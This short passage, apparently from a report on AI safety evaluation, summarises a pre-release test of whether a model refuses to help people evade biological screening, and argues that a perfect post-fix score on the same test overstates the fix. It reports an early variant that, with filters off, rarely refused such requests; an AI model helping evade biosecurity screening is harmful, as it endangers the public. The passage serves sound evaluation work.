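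SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such sequence, in a test of whether the model refuses to help people evade biological screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The update may well have fixed the problem, but the perfect score came from the same test that had prompted the update, so only new requests of a different design could show how far the fix extends.
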